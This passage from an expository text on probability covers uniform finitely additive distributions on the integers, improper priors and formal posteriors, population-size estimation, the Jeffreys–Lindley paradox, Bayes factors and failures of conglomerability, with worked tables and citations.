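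A finitely additive probability can give the residue classes modulo m equal probability for every m without being shift invariant. An example uses the numbers k! + k, which begin 2, 4, 9, 28, 125, 726. When k is at least m, k! is divisible by m, so k! + k leaves the same remainder as k. The uniform distributions on the first n of these numbers therefore give each residue class a probability that approaches 1/m as n grows. Their finitely additive limits give each class probability exactly 1/m, but they also give probability 1 to the set of these numbers, which contains only nine of the first million positive integers. A shift-invariant probability must give this set probability 0. The gaps between its members keep growing, so the set and its first m − 1 shifts overlap in only finitely many integers, which have total probability 0. Shift invariance makes the probabilities of these m sets equal,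 and they add up to at most 1, so each is at most 1/m for every m.

The table gives the possible probabilities of five sets, first under the finitely additive limits of the distributions Pₙ and then under each of the three conditions.

| Set | Limits of Pₙ | Agreement with density | Shift invariance | Equal residue classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Perfect squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
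| First digit 1 | 1/9 to 5/9 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Runs from n² to n² + n − 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Numbers k! + k | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

In the third row, agreement with density allows more values than the limits of Pₙ do. The value 0 comes from the uniform distributions on the integers from 2·10ᵏ to 10ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, none of which begins with 1. A set with density d makes up a share close to d of the integers below either end of this range, so it also makes up a share close to d of the range. The finitely additive limits as k grows therefore agree with density wherever it exists, but they give probability 0 to the integers that begin with 1. Limits of the uniform distributions on the ranges from 10ᵏ to 2·10ᵏ − 1 give these integers probability 1, and mixtures of the two kinds of limit give every value in between.

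Schirokauer and Kadane found the same effect in a set whose share varies only between ½ and ⅔. Sleziak and Ziman showed that, in general, if a probability agrees with density, its value for a set can be anything from the largest density of a subset to the smallest density of a set that contains it. Every finitely additive limit of the distributions Pₙ agrees with density, but these examples show that some probabilities that agree with density are not such limits. The equivalence stated by Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié therefore holds in only one direction.

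The choice of condition also matters for a well-known claim in number theory, that two random integers have no common factor above 1 with probability 6/π², or about 0.61. Lei and Kadane (2018), in *On the probability that two random integers are coprime*, extended the three conditions to pairs of integers. The probability is always 6/π² under agreement with density, but can be anything from 0 to 6/π² under either of the other conditions. It cannot be higher because a prime p divides both integers with probability 1/p². Excluding pairs that share a factor of 2, then 3, then 5, and so on leaves a probability of at most (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/25)…, which equals 6/π². The probability can be 0 because there are arbitrarily large square blocks of pairs in which every pair has a common factor above 1. Uniform distributions on increasingly large blocks of this kind have shift-invariant limits that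 assign probability 0 to the set of coprime pairs.

Schirokauer and Kadane decline to call any of the three conditions the correct one and leave the choice to whoever needs a uniform distribution. Kerkvliet (2015) argues in *The supertask of an infinite lottery* that any reasonable notion of uniformity must at least give equal probability to all residue classes of the same modulus.

### Other growing sets

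Limits of uniform distributions can fail even that minimum. In the earlier example, the growing sets contain about n² even numbers but only about n odd ones, so the probability of an even number approaches 1. Every finitely additive limit of the uniform distributions on those sets therefore gives the even numbers probability 1, and so fails all three conditions.

Any other value is possible too. Kerkvliet imagines a lottery in which infinitely many gods take turns to remove a ball at random from an urn until one ball is left. Each ball has probability 0 of being the last, but he proves that the description of the lottery allows any probability from 0 to 1 for an even last ball. His proof includes a recipe for growing sets. For a target of ⅓, the recipe starts with {1} and adds one integer at a time. It adds the smallest unused even number if the share of even numbers is at most ⅓, and the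 smallest unused odd number otherwise. Every integer eventually enters the set, and the share of even numbers approaches ⅓. With small adjustments, the recipe works for any target from 0 to 1 and for any infinite set whose complement is also infinite.

So "the limit of uniform distributions on growing sets" does not describe any particular finitely additive probability. To get ½ for the even numbers, one has to add the integers to the sets in roughly their usual order, and treating the integers equally gives no reason to do so. There may be another reason to use that order, for instance if a larger N means a longer production run, but it is then an assumption about N.

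Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié looked for a property that all these limits share. Suppose one tosses a coin for every integer, with probability p of heads, and collects the integers that get heads. They prove that, for any choice of growing sets, with probability 1 over the tosses, a limit of the uniform distributions gives the collected set probability p. Limits of uniform distributions on sets of even numbers also have this property, so they consider it necessary but not sufficient for uniformity.

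### The interior and the escaping probability

The distributions Pₙ thus have the flat prior as their rescaled limit and also have finitely additive limits that agree with density. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2021), in *Improper versus finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities*, prove that the two kinds of limit do not correspond to each other, although several authors, among them the philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Mervyn Stone, took the behavior of Pₙ as a sign that they do. Given any sequence of probability distributions under which the probability of every finite set goes to 0, and any improper prior on the integers, there is another sequence that has that prior as its rescaled limit and the same finitely additive limits as the first.

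For the uniform distributions, one only has to alter the probabilities of the integers up to √n. Let r be √n rounded down. Under Pₙ, the first r integers have a total probability of r/n, which is at most 1/√n. Keep this total, but divide it among those integers in proportion to the weights of the chosen improper prior, and leave every integer from r + 1 to n with probability 1/n. Call the result Qₙ. Two things follow:

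- The probability of any event differs between Pₙ and Qₙ by at most r/n, which goes to 0. The two sequences therefore have the same finitely additive limits.
- As n grows, r eventually passes any fixed integer. From then on, the ratios between the probabilities of the integers up to that point are those of the chosen prior, which is therefore the rescaled limit of Qₙ.

When n is a million, r is 1,000. The table compares the uniform distribution with two altered versions, one based on the weights 1/k that Jeffreys used for the tramcars and the other on the weights 2ᵏ.

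| n = 1,000,000 | Uniform | Altered with 1/k | Altered with 2ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of {1, …, 1,000} | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability of an even number | 0.5 | 0.49995 | 0.50017 |
| Probability of 2 divided by probability of 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The first two rows hardly differ between the columns, and in the limit the probability of an even number is ½ in all three. The ratios in the last row do not get closer to each other as n grows. The rescaled limit depends on how the distributions divide their probability within a fixed range of integers, however little probability remains there. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié call this the behaviour inside the domain. The finitely additive limits give every such range probability 0 and depend on how the distributions divide the probability that escapes it.

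The finitely additive limits of the beta distributions that approach Haldane's prior also preserve information that the rescaled limit loses, namely how the probability is split between the two edges. If the parameter a is always three times b, every finitely additive limit gives probability ¼ to the values below 0.01 and ¾ to the values above 0.99, and the same holds for any other cut-offs, however close to 0 and 1. But these limits give probability 0 to the whole interval from 0.01 to 0.99, so within it they are the same for Haldane's prior as for a constant density.

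The theorem shows that neither limit determines the other, even though an analyst who specifies the whole sequence can have both. It doesn't require that anyone would choose Qₙ as a prior, so the abrupt change in Qₙ's rule at √n is no objection to it. The only connection that Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié find between the limits is that if the rescaled limit is improper, the finitely additive limits give every finite set probability 0. They conclude that such a finitely additive probability is not the counterpart of any improper prior. This counts against Schirokauer and Kadane's suggestion that finitely additive probabilities are a useful test-bed for understanding improper priors, at least where the result depends on the weights of particular integers.

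The posterior from Bayes' theorem can depend on those weights. In the factory example with the serial numbers 2 and 3, the posterior probability that N = 3 is about 0.33 under the uniform prior with a ceiling of a million. It is about 0.53 under the prior altered with the weights 1/k, although the two priors' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001.

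## Turning an improper prior into a posterior

An analyst updates an improper prior with the same arithmetic as a proper one, multiplying each weight by the likelihood and then dividing each product by the sum of the products. If that sum is finite, the result is an ordinary probability distribution, even though the prior is not. It is called the formal posterior because the analyst has used Bayes' formula without Bayes' theorem to justify it. If the sum is infinite, the hypotheses have no posterior probabilities, although some theories accept an infinite measure as a posterior.

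### Serial numbers under a flat prior

Suppose the analyst in the factory now draws k different items out of N, and the largest number among them is m. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k items out of N, all equally likely, so the likelihood is 1/C(N, k) when N is at least m, and 0 when N is smaller. The flat prior gives every N the same weight, so the posterior is proportional to this likelihood.

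For k of at least 2, an identity gives the sum:

1/C(N, k) = k/(k − 1) · [1/C(N − 1, k − 1) − 1/C(N, k − 1)]

When one adds these terms from N = m onwards, the second part of each term cancels the first part of the next. Only the first part of the first term remains, so the sum is k/(k − 1) · 1/C(m − 1, k − 1). Starting the sum just above some number x, which must be at least m, and dividing by the full sum gives the probability that N is larger than x:

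P(N > x | data) = C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(x, k − 1)

With two items this is (m − 1)/x.

The mean requires summing N/C(N, k), which equals k/C(N − 1, k − 1). This is the same kind of sum with k − 1 in place of k, so the mean is finite only when k is at least 3, and it then equals (m − 1)(k − 1)/(k − 2). The variance is finite only when k is at least 4. Höhle and Held (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population*, derive simple formulas for both and recommend the problem for undergraduate courses because it is easy to state and lends itself to applications.

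The table shows the formal posterior when the largest number is 60.

| Items drawn | P(N = 60) | P(N ≤ 120) | Median of N | Mean of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.508 | 118 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.760 | 84 | 118 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.884 | 75 | 88.5 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.945 | 70 | 78.7 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.999 | 64 | 66.4 |

With two items, the posterior is proper and has a sensible median, but its mean is infinite. Putting a ceiling on N makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on the ceiling. It is 178 with a ceiling of a thousand, 575 with a million and 983 with a billion. The median hardly changes once the ceiling is high, so it is the safer estimate.

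### A single serial number

With only one item, the likelihood is 1/N and the sum 1/60 + 1/61 + 1/62 + … is infinite, so the flat prior has no formal posterior. A prior truncated at a ceiling M always gives a posterior, and the next table shows how the probability that N is at most 120 depends on M.

| Ceiling M | One item | Two items | Three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.540 | 0.763 |
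| 1,000,000 | 0.073 | 0.508 | 0.760 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.042 | 0.508 | 0.760 |

The last two columns converge to the values of the formal posterior. The first tends to zero, because the products up to 120 have a fixed sum while the sum of all the products grows like the logarithm of M. With one item, the median is 244 for the lowest ceiling, about 7,700 for the middle one and about 244,000 for the highest.

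One serial number is still highly informative. With a ceiling of a billion, it raises the probability that N is at most 120 from about one in eight million to 4 per cent. But the flat prior favours large values so strongly that N still probably exceeds 120, and if an analyst picked the high ceiling merely for convenience, that conclusion would be a consequence of the choice.

Jeffreys's weights of 1/N for the tramcar problem make the sum finite. The probability that N is at most 120 is then 0.506, almost the same as with two items and a flat prior. If the prior weights are 1/Nᶜ, the products fall like 1/N^(c + k) for large N. The posterior is proper when c + k exceeds 1 and has a finite mean when c + k exceeds 2, so drawing one more item has the same effect on these conditions as raising c by 1.

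### When more data do not help

In many problems a few observations are enough to make the posterior proper. *Improper Priors* (2016), a blog post, uses the example of a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown standard deviation σ, where σ has a constant prior density on the positive numbers. After one observation, the prior times the likelihood falls only like 1/σ for large σ, so the area under it is infinite. After a second observation, it falls like 1/σ² and the area is finite.

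The same post warns that a prior density of exp(x²) on the whole line would never produce a proper posterior, however many normally distributed observations were used. That is too pessimistic if x is the mean of a normal distribution with a known variance. With a variance of 1, the likelihood of three observations falls like exp(−3x²/2), fast enough to overcome the prior. In the serial-number problem, however, the weights 2ᴺ never produce a proper posterior, because the likelihood falls only like a power of N and the sum is infinite however many items are observed.

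A flat prior can also fail to give a proper posterior for every sample size. *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) gives an example in which each observation comes, with equal probability, from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ or from one with mean 0. All the observations might have come from the second distribution, in which case they contain no information about θ. The likelihood therefore stays above a fixed positive number however far θ is from the data, so the area under it is infinite.

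Bioche and Druilhet show that Haldane's prior for an unknown chance p gives a proper formal posterior if the trials include at least one success and one failure. If all ten trials fail, the product of the prior and the likelihood is (1 − p)⁹/p, and the area under it near 0 is infinite. Beta priors that approach Haldane's prior still have posteriors in this case, but these concentrate at p = 0, so in the limit ten failures would make the analyst certain that success is impossible.

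### Why truncated posteriors converge

The usual justification for a formal posterior is that it approximates the posterior from a proper prior with a high enough ceiling. Berger and colleagues prove this using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The divergence of Q from P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

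The proof is short on the integers. Let F be the formal posterior, K a finite set with positive probability under F, and F_K the posterior from the prior truncated to K.

- Truncation leaves the ratios between the weights in K unchanged and sets all other weights to 0. So F_K(θ) = F(θ)/F(K) for every θ in K, and F_K is 0 elsewhere.
- The ratio F_K(θ)/F(θ) is therefore 1/F(K) throughout K. Its logarithm is a constant, so the average is the same constant, and the divergence of F_K from F is −log F(K).
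- As K grows to include every integer, F(K) approaches 1, because F is countably additive. The divergence therefore goes to 0.

The direction of the comparison matters. The divergence of F from F_K is infinite however large K is, because F gives some probability to values that F_K rules out. But the proof also implies that, regardless of direction, the two posteriors' probabilities for any event differ by at most 1 − F(K).

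For two serial numbers, the larger being 60, this bound is 59/M, which is about 6 per cent for a ceiling of a thousand and 0.006 per cent for a million. The ceiling has to be above 5,900 to keep the bound below 1 per cent. If the larger number were 60,000, the ceiling would have to be almost six million, so no single ceiling keeps the bound that low for all possible data. The formal posterior is a pointwise limit, meaning that the data stay fixed while the ceiling rises. Convergence is harder to achieve when the error is averaged over the data.

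The result also applies to so many priors that it gives no reason to choose any particular one. Berger and colleagues remark that it seems at first sight to justify virtually any improper prior. If an analyst draws three items, the largest numbered 60, and gives each N a prior weight of N instead of 1, the posterior is still proper and still the limit of the truncated posteriors. But the probability that N is at most 120 falls from 0.760 under the flat prior to 0.513.

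Approximations other than truncation also work. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié prove the same convergence for any proper priors that, after rescaling, rise steadily towards the improper prior at every point without exceeding it. Geometric distributions approach the flat prior in this way as w decreases to 0, and so do normal distributions on the real line as their variance grows.

A rescaled limit alone does not guarantee that the posteriors converge to the formal posterior. For example, a prior might put half its probability on a single integer near √n and spread the other half uniformly over {1, …, n}. Its rescaled limit is the flat prior, because the special integer eventually passes any fixed point. If the data are two serial numbers, the larger being 60, the likelihood of the special integer is about 2/n. Multiplying the prior by 2n gives that integer a weight of about n, so its weight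 times its likelihood is about 2. The corresponding products for all the other integers add up to about 2/59. The posterior probability of the special integer therefore approaches 59/60, and almost all the posterior probability moves off to infinity even though the flat prior has a proper formal posterior.

Converging posteriors do not identify a prior either. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié consider an observation equal to an unknown integer θ plus a random fraction between 0 and 1. The observation reveals θ exactly, so every prior that gives positive weight to each possible value of θ leads to the same posterior. Poisson priors with growing means therefore give the same posterior as the flat prior, or any other improper prior with positive weights, although the Poisson priors themselves have no limit, even after rescaling.

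### Counting ticks by removal

Ecologists face a harder version of the factory problem when they estimate the size of an animal population. In removal sampling, they pass over the same area several times and keep what they catch. If each pass catches the same share of the remaining animals, the catches shrink, and how quickly they shrink indicates this capture rate and hence the population size N. Both the capture rate and N are unknown.

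In *A cautionary note on Bayesian estimation of population size by removal sampling*, Bord, Bioche and Druilhet (2018) found that default improper priors lead either to an improper posterior or to an infinite estimate of the population size N. Weakly informative priors, which are proper but very spread out, gave unstable estimates that depended heavily on the priors' settings.

The cause lies in the likelihood. Bord (2016) considers catches of 13, 8 and 10 in *Estimation Bayésienne de l’abondance de tiques Ixodes ricinus par « removal sampling »*, a talk about the same work. A small population with a high capture rate could have produced these catches, but so could an enormous population from which each pass took a negligible share. If the population size N grows while the capture rate falls so that their product λ stays the same, the likelihood approaches that of independent Poisson counts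 with mean λ, which is positive. So the data never rule out large populations with small capture rates.

The prior on the capture rate therefore has to do so. Suppose this prior is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and each N has prior weight 1/Nᶜ. When N is large, only capture rates around λ/N fit the data. The probability that the beta prior gives to such small rates falls like 1/Nᵃ, so the posterior weight of N falls like 1/N^(a + c). Bord concludes that the posterior is proper exactly when a + c exceeds 1, and that the posterior mean of N is finite exactly when a + c exceeds 2. The parameter b, which controls the shape of the prior near a capture rate of 1, does not affect either condition.

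| Prior on the capture rate | Prior weight of N | a + c | Posterior | Mean of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys's prior (a = b = ½) | 1 | 0.5 | improper | none |
| Uniform (a = b = 1) | 1 | 1 | improper | none |
| Jeffreys's prior | 1/N | 1.5 | proper | infinite |
| Uniform | 1/N | 2 | proper | infinite |
| Uniform | 1/N² | 3 | proper | finite |

These thresholds look like the ones for serial numbers, with a in place of k, the number of items drawn. Collecting more data increases k but not a, which is part of the prior, so more passes over the area never turn an improper posterior into a proper one. Even if the catches drop so sharply that huge populations are very implausible, their likelihoods are not zero, and a flat prior gives equal weight to infinitely many of them.

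Ecologists also use a uniform prior on N up to some large ceiling. The ceiling guarantees a proper posterior, but if the prior on the capture rate is also uniform, the posterior falls like 1/N, as it does with a single serial number. Raising the ceiling then pushes the probability of any fixed range towards 0, although with sharply falling catches this might be noticeable only at unrealistically high ceilings.

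Bord and colleagues also simulated a population of 50 with a capture rate of 0.3, using only priors that give a finite mean. The typical error in N was 43 to 51 per cent when a + c was 3, 23 to 26 per cent when it was 4, and 18 or 19 per cent when it was 5 or more. For a population of 500, the errors were smaller throughout and depended less on the prior. They recommend stabilising the estimate by penalising either small capture rates or large populations. In the simulated population of 50, however, the error in the capture rate rose from about a third to 42 per cent as a + c went from 3 to 7. The stability also comes partly from the analyst's opinion about the capture rate, which a default prior was supposed to avoid.

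### A test in which the constant does not cancel

An improper prior causes a different problem when it applies to only one of two competing hypotheses. Suppose a measurement x comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean θ. One hypothesis is that θ = 0, and the other is that θ is a positive integer. The analyst gives each hypothesis a probability of ½ and, under the second, treats the integers from 1 to n as equally likely.

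Write φ(x) for the normal density with mean 0 and variance 1. The likelihood of θ = 0 is φ(x), while the average likelihood under the other hypothesis is (φ(x − 1) + … + φ(x − n))/n. Dividing the first by the second gives the posterior odds for θ = 0:

odds = n · φ(x) / (φ(x − 1) + … + φ(x − n))

For a fixed x, the sum in the denominator soon stops growing, because integers far from x contribute almost nothing. The odds therefore grow in proportion to n. The table shows this for x = 3, a measurement three standard deviations from 0.

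| n | Odds for θ = 0 | Posterior probability of θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,452 | 0.9998 |

A conventional significance test would reject θ = 0 here, since a measurement at least this far from 0 occurs only 0.27 per cent of the time when θ is 0. But an analyst with a wide enough prior becomes nearly certain that θ = 0. This conflict is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, named after Harold Jeffreys and the statistician Dennis Lindley.

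For any particular n, the calculation is correct. If θ were equally likely to be any integer up to a million, a measurement of 3 would be very unlikely, and it would be less unlikely if θ were 0. But when an analyst chooses a million to express ignorance, that choice in effect determines the answer.

Using the flat prior directly still leaves an arbitrary choice. If every positive integer gets a weight of c instead of 1/n, the odds are φ(x) divided by the product of c and the sum. In estimation, c cancels because it multiplies every product, but here it multiplies only the products for the second hypothesis, so it stays in the answer. Bioche and Druilhet describe the continuous version, in which θ can be any real number and has a constant density of 1 under the second hypothesis. The posterior probability of θ = 0 is then at most 0.285, even if the measurement is exactly 0. A density of 0.1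 would raise this cap to 0.80.

The rescaled limit explains why wider and wider proper priors lead to certainty that θ = 0. The whole prior puts ½ on 0 and 1/(2n) on each integer from 1 to n. As n grows, the weight of every positive integer goes to 0 while the weight of 0 stays at ½, so the rescaled limit is a point mass at 0. Bioche and Druilhet see no paradox in this, because the limiting prior already gives θ = 0 probability 1, as the limiting posterior does.

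That explains the mathematics, but it doesn't help the analyst, who gave the second hypothesis a probability of ½ and never meant to rule it out. A finitely additive limit of the same priors keeps that probability, giving the positive integers a total of ½. But it leads to the same posterior, because it gives every finite set of positive integers probability 0, so the average likelihood under the second hypothesis is also 0.

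The outcome also depends on how the likelihood behaves at extreme parameter values. In the normal example it goes to 0, and widening the prior makes the analyst certain of one hypothesis. Bioche and Druilhet prove that if the likelihood instead approaches that of the single value being tested, the posterior probabilities of the two hypotheses return to their prior values as the prior widens. They illustrate this with a choice between Poisson, binomial and negative binomial distributions, each with prior probability ⅓. The binomial and negative binomial families contain distributions that are more and more like the Poisson, and as the prior widens, nearly all its probability falls on these. In the limit each family again has probability ⅓, whatever the data.

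### Repairs for Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. It equals the posterior odds when the prior odds are even, as in the example above. Statisticians have several ways to get a definite Bayes factor despite the arbitrary constant.

The constant cancels from the Bayes factor if both hypotheses contain it. For example, if the spread of the measurements is also unknown, the analyst can use the same improper prior for it under both hypotheses, provided the spread means the same thing in each. For a parameter that only one hypothesis has, the most direct solution is a proper prior whose width the analyst can defend. Jeffreys used a Cauchy distribution for this, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails. The Bayes factor still depends on the width, but the analyst has given a reason for choosing it.

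In 1982 David Spiegelhalter and Adrian Smith proposed another way to fix the constant. They imagined the smallest usable data set that favours the simpler hypothesis as strongly as possible, and chose the constant that makes the Bayes factor for those data equal to 1. In the continuous example, that data set is a single measurement of exactly 0, so the constant density has to be about 0.4. A real measurement of 3 then gives odds of about 0.011 for θ = 0.

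An analyst can also use part of the data to turn the improper prior into a proper posterior, then use that posterior as the prior for the rest. Suppose the two measurements are 3 and 2, and θ is again either 0 or a positive integer. Under the hypothesis that θ is a positive integer, the flat prior and the first measurement give a proper posterior for θ, in which the constant cancels. Using this posterior as the prior for the second measurement gives a Bayes factor of 0.245 for θ = 0. If the order of the measurements is swapped, the Bayes factor is 0.019, so the strength of the evidence depends on which measurement the analyst uses first.

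James Berger and Luis Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor (1996) removes this dependence by averaging over all the ways to choose the part set aside. In the example, the geometric average is 0.068 and the arithmetic average is 0.132. Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor (1995) replaces the training data with the whole likelihood raised to a power between 0 and 1, so no particular measurement has to be set aside. With a power of ½, the Bayes factor in the example is 0.061. All three values count against θ = 0, but the largest is about twice the smallest, and the analyst still has to choose a type of average or a power.

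## Conditional probabilities that contradict the overall probability

A formal posterior is an ordinary probability distribution for any one set of data, but the posteriors for all possible data can together contradict the model they come from. In an example by the statisticians Fraser, Monette and Ng, an event has probability 1/3 for every value of the parameter, yet its posterior probability under a flat prior is at least 2/3 for every possible set of data. This cannot happen with a proper prior, because the event's overall probability would be an average of its probabilities given the parameter, which is 1/3, and also an average of its posterior probabilities, which is at least 2/3.

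### Averages and partitions

Suppose a factory has three machines, and 2, 3 and 5 per cent of what they produce is defective. Between 2 and 5 per cent of the factory's whole output is then defective, no matter how much each machine produces. De Finetti named the general form of this property conglomerability. A partition is a list of events C₁, C₂, … of which exactly one happens. A probability P is conglomerable in a partition if P(A) lies within the range of the conditional probabilities P(A | Cᵢ) for every event A.

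In a finite partition whose members all have positive probability, this always holds:

- A can happen only together with exactly one of the Cᵢ, so finite additivity gives P(A) = P(A and C₁) + … + P(A and Cₙ).
- Each term equals P(A | Cᵢ) · P(Cᵢ).
- If no P(A | Cᵢ) is larger than U, the sum is at most U · (P(C₁) + … + P(Cₙ)), which is U. The same argument works for a lower bound.

Countable additivity extends the proof to partitions with countably many members, but finite additivity alone does not, because the probabilities of infinitely many members can then add up to less than 1, or even to 0. If a member has probability 0, the usual formula for a probability conditional on it also requires dividing 0 by 0. *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1984) cites a proof by Lester Dubins that one can still assign conditional probabilities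 consistently in such cases. For a limit of uniform distributions, the natural choice is the limit of their conditional probabilities.

### Two random integers

Schervish and colleagues give an example that goes back to Paul Lévy. Two positive integers i and j are each drawn from a "uniform" distribution that gives every finite set probability 0, and A is the event that i is less than j. Given i = 5, only five values of j make A false, so A has probability 1, and the same holds for any other value of i. Given j = 5, only four values of i make A true, so A has probability 0, and the same holds for any other value of j. Conglomerability in the partition by i requires P(A) = 1, and conglomerability in the partition by j requires P(A) = 0, so at least one of the two must fail.

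The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1994), in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, blames this contradiction on careless use of infinity. He starts with a finite array in which i runs from 1 to M, j runs from 1 to N, and all MN pairs are equally likely. Counting the pairs with i less than j gives

P(i < j) = (2N − M − 1)/(2N) if M ≤ N, and (N − 1)/(2M) if M ≥ N.

Counting also gives the conditional probabilities, which are (N − 5)/N given i = 5 and 4/M given j = 5.

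| M | N | P(i < j), given i = 5 | P(i < j), given j = 5 | P(i < j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.4995 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999995 | 0.004 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.000004 | 0.0005 |

The conditional probabilities are close to 1 and 0 in every row, but the overall probability depends on the shape of the array. If the ratio R = M/N converges as M and N grow, P(i < j) approaches 1 − R/2 when R is at most 1, and 1/(2R) when R is larger, so the limit can be anything from 0 to 1. Jaynes concludes that starting with two infinite ranges discards R, the one number that determines the answer.

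He draws a general rule from this: "passage to a limit should always be the last operation, not the first". Conglomerability holds on a finite array, so he argues that it cannot fail on an infinite set approached as a limit of finite sets.

He is right that the question has no answer until somebody fixes R. But taking the limit last does not remove the conflict. If M equals N and we calculate everything on the finite array before letting it grow, the overall probability approaches ½, while the probability given any fixed i, such as i = 5, approaches 1. These limits violate conglomerability, although the probabilities on each finite array satisfy it. On an array of 1,000 by 1,000, the probability of A is 0.995 given i = 5 but only 0.1 given i = 900, and the average over all columns is 0.4995. As the array grows, the columns with low probabilities shift to larger i, eventually passing any fixed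 value.

Jaynes avoids the violation by looking at all the columns of each array together, some of which always have a low conditional probability. He also notes that numbering the columns from the far end would reverse the result, since the probability given any fixed column would approach 0. So the limits depend on what one holds fixed, and a pair of random integers gives no reason to prefer one choice. A statistician has a reason to hold the data fixed, because they are known and stay the same however large the ceiling on the parameter becomes.

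### A single random integer

The same failure occurs without an unspecified ratio like M/N. Under a finitely additive limit of the uniform distributions Pₙ on {1, …, n}, a random integer is odd with probability ½. We can sort the positive integers into groups of one odd and nine even numbers. 1 goes with the even numbers from 2 to 18, 3 with those from 20 to 36, and so on, so that every integer belongs to exactly one group. The ten members of a group have equal weights, so given any group, the integer is odd with probability 1/10.

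Under Pₙ itself, the conditional probabilities average to the overall probability because some groups are incomplete. If n is 1,800, the first hundred groups are complete and contain 1,000 integers, of which 100 are odd. The remaining 800 odd numbers belong to groups whose even members are all larger than 1,800, so the conditional probability of an odd number in those groups is 1. The overall probability is (1,000/1,800) · 1/10 + (800/1,800) · 1 = ½. As n grows, each group eventually becomes complete, but about 4/9 of the integers up to n always belong to incomplete groups.

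The gap between the conditional and overall probabilities can be much wider. The probability that an integer is not a multiple of 100 is 0.99. If we divide the integers into groups that each contain one non-multiple of 100 and 99 multiples, that probability falls to 0.01 given any group.

Every finitely additive probability is a mixture of a countably additive one and a "purely" finitely additive one, which has no countably additive part. Schervish and colleagues proved that the gap between an event's probability and the range of its conditional probabilities on a countable partition is at most the weight of the purely finitely additive part. They also showed that some choices of event and partition bring the gap as close to this bound as one likes. A uniform probability on the integers is purely finitely additive, so its gaps can be arbitrarily close to 1.

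Every probability that is finitely but not countably additive therefore fails conglomerability in some partition. Countable additivity guarantees conglomerability only in countable partitions. *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) shows, under some technical assumptions, that countably additive probabilities can fail it in uncountable partitions. The lecture notes *Remarks on Improper "Ignorance" Priors* warn that calculations with improper priors have the same problem, because improper priors are connected with finitely additive probabilities.

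### A flat prior against its model

An improper prior gives many events infinite weight and no overall probability, so we often cannot check conglomerability directly. But a statistical model has two partitions, one by the parameter θ and one by the data x, and we can compare their conditional probabilities. Inference is strongly inconsistent if some event's posterior probability exceeds its probability given the parameter by at least a fixed positive amount for every x and θ. This cannot happen under a proper prior, because both sets of conditional probabilities average to the same overall probability.

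Fraser, Monette and Ng published their example in 1985. The parameter θ is a positive integer, and the observation x is equally likely to be [θ/2], 2θ or 2θ + 1. Here [θ/2] means θ/2 rounded down, except that [1/2] counts as 1. If θ = 10, x is 5, 20 or 21. An observation of x = 10 could have come from θ = 5, 20 or 21.

Let A be the event that x = [θ/2]. It has probability 1/3 for every θ. Under the flat prior, if x = 10, then θ is 5, 20 or 21, each with posterior probability 1/3. A is true for 20 and 21, so its posterior probability is 2/3. The same holds for every x above 1. For x = 1, the posterior probability of A is 1, because A is true for all three possible values of θ.

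An analyst who believes this posterior should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if A is true. Whatever θ is, the ticket wins only a third of the time, so the seller gains about 27 cents per ticket on average without knowing θ. A Dutch book is a system of bets that favours one side whatever the truth is. Eaton and Freedman (2004) state in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors* that Dutch books and strong inconsistency are generally equivalent. They make a Dutch book against a frequently recommended prior for covariance matrices, so the problem is not confined to invented examples.

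Now suppose instead that θ is uniform on {1, …, 1,000}. There are 3,000 equally likely pairs of θ and x.

| Observation x | Probability of such an x | Posterior probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 to 499 | 0.498 | 2/3 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 1/2 |
| 501 to 2,001 | 0.5003 | 0 |

When x is above 500, both 2x and 2x + 1 exceed the ceiling, so θ must be [x/2] and A is false. Under this prior, x is above 500 about half the time. The rest of the time, the posterior probability of A is about 2/3. Over all x, the posterior probability of A averages exactly 1/3, as it must under the model.

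The proportions stay the same for any large ceiling n. About half the predicted observations lie above n/2, where the truncated posterior gives θ = [x/2] probability 1 and the flat prior's posterior gives it only 1/3. Yet for any fixed x, the two posteriors are identical whenever n is at least 2x + 1. The incomplete groups showed the same pattern, but here x is something a statistician might observe.

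Berger and colleagues suggest giving θ a weight of 1/θ instead. For x = 10, the three possible values of θ then have weights 1/5, 1/20 and 1/21, and the posterior probability of A is 0.33, approaching 1/3 as x grows. This prior is also improper, so an infinite total weight alone does not cause the conflict.

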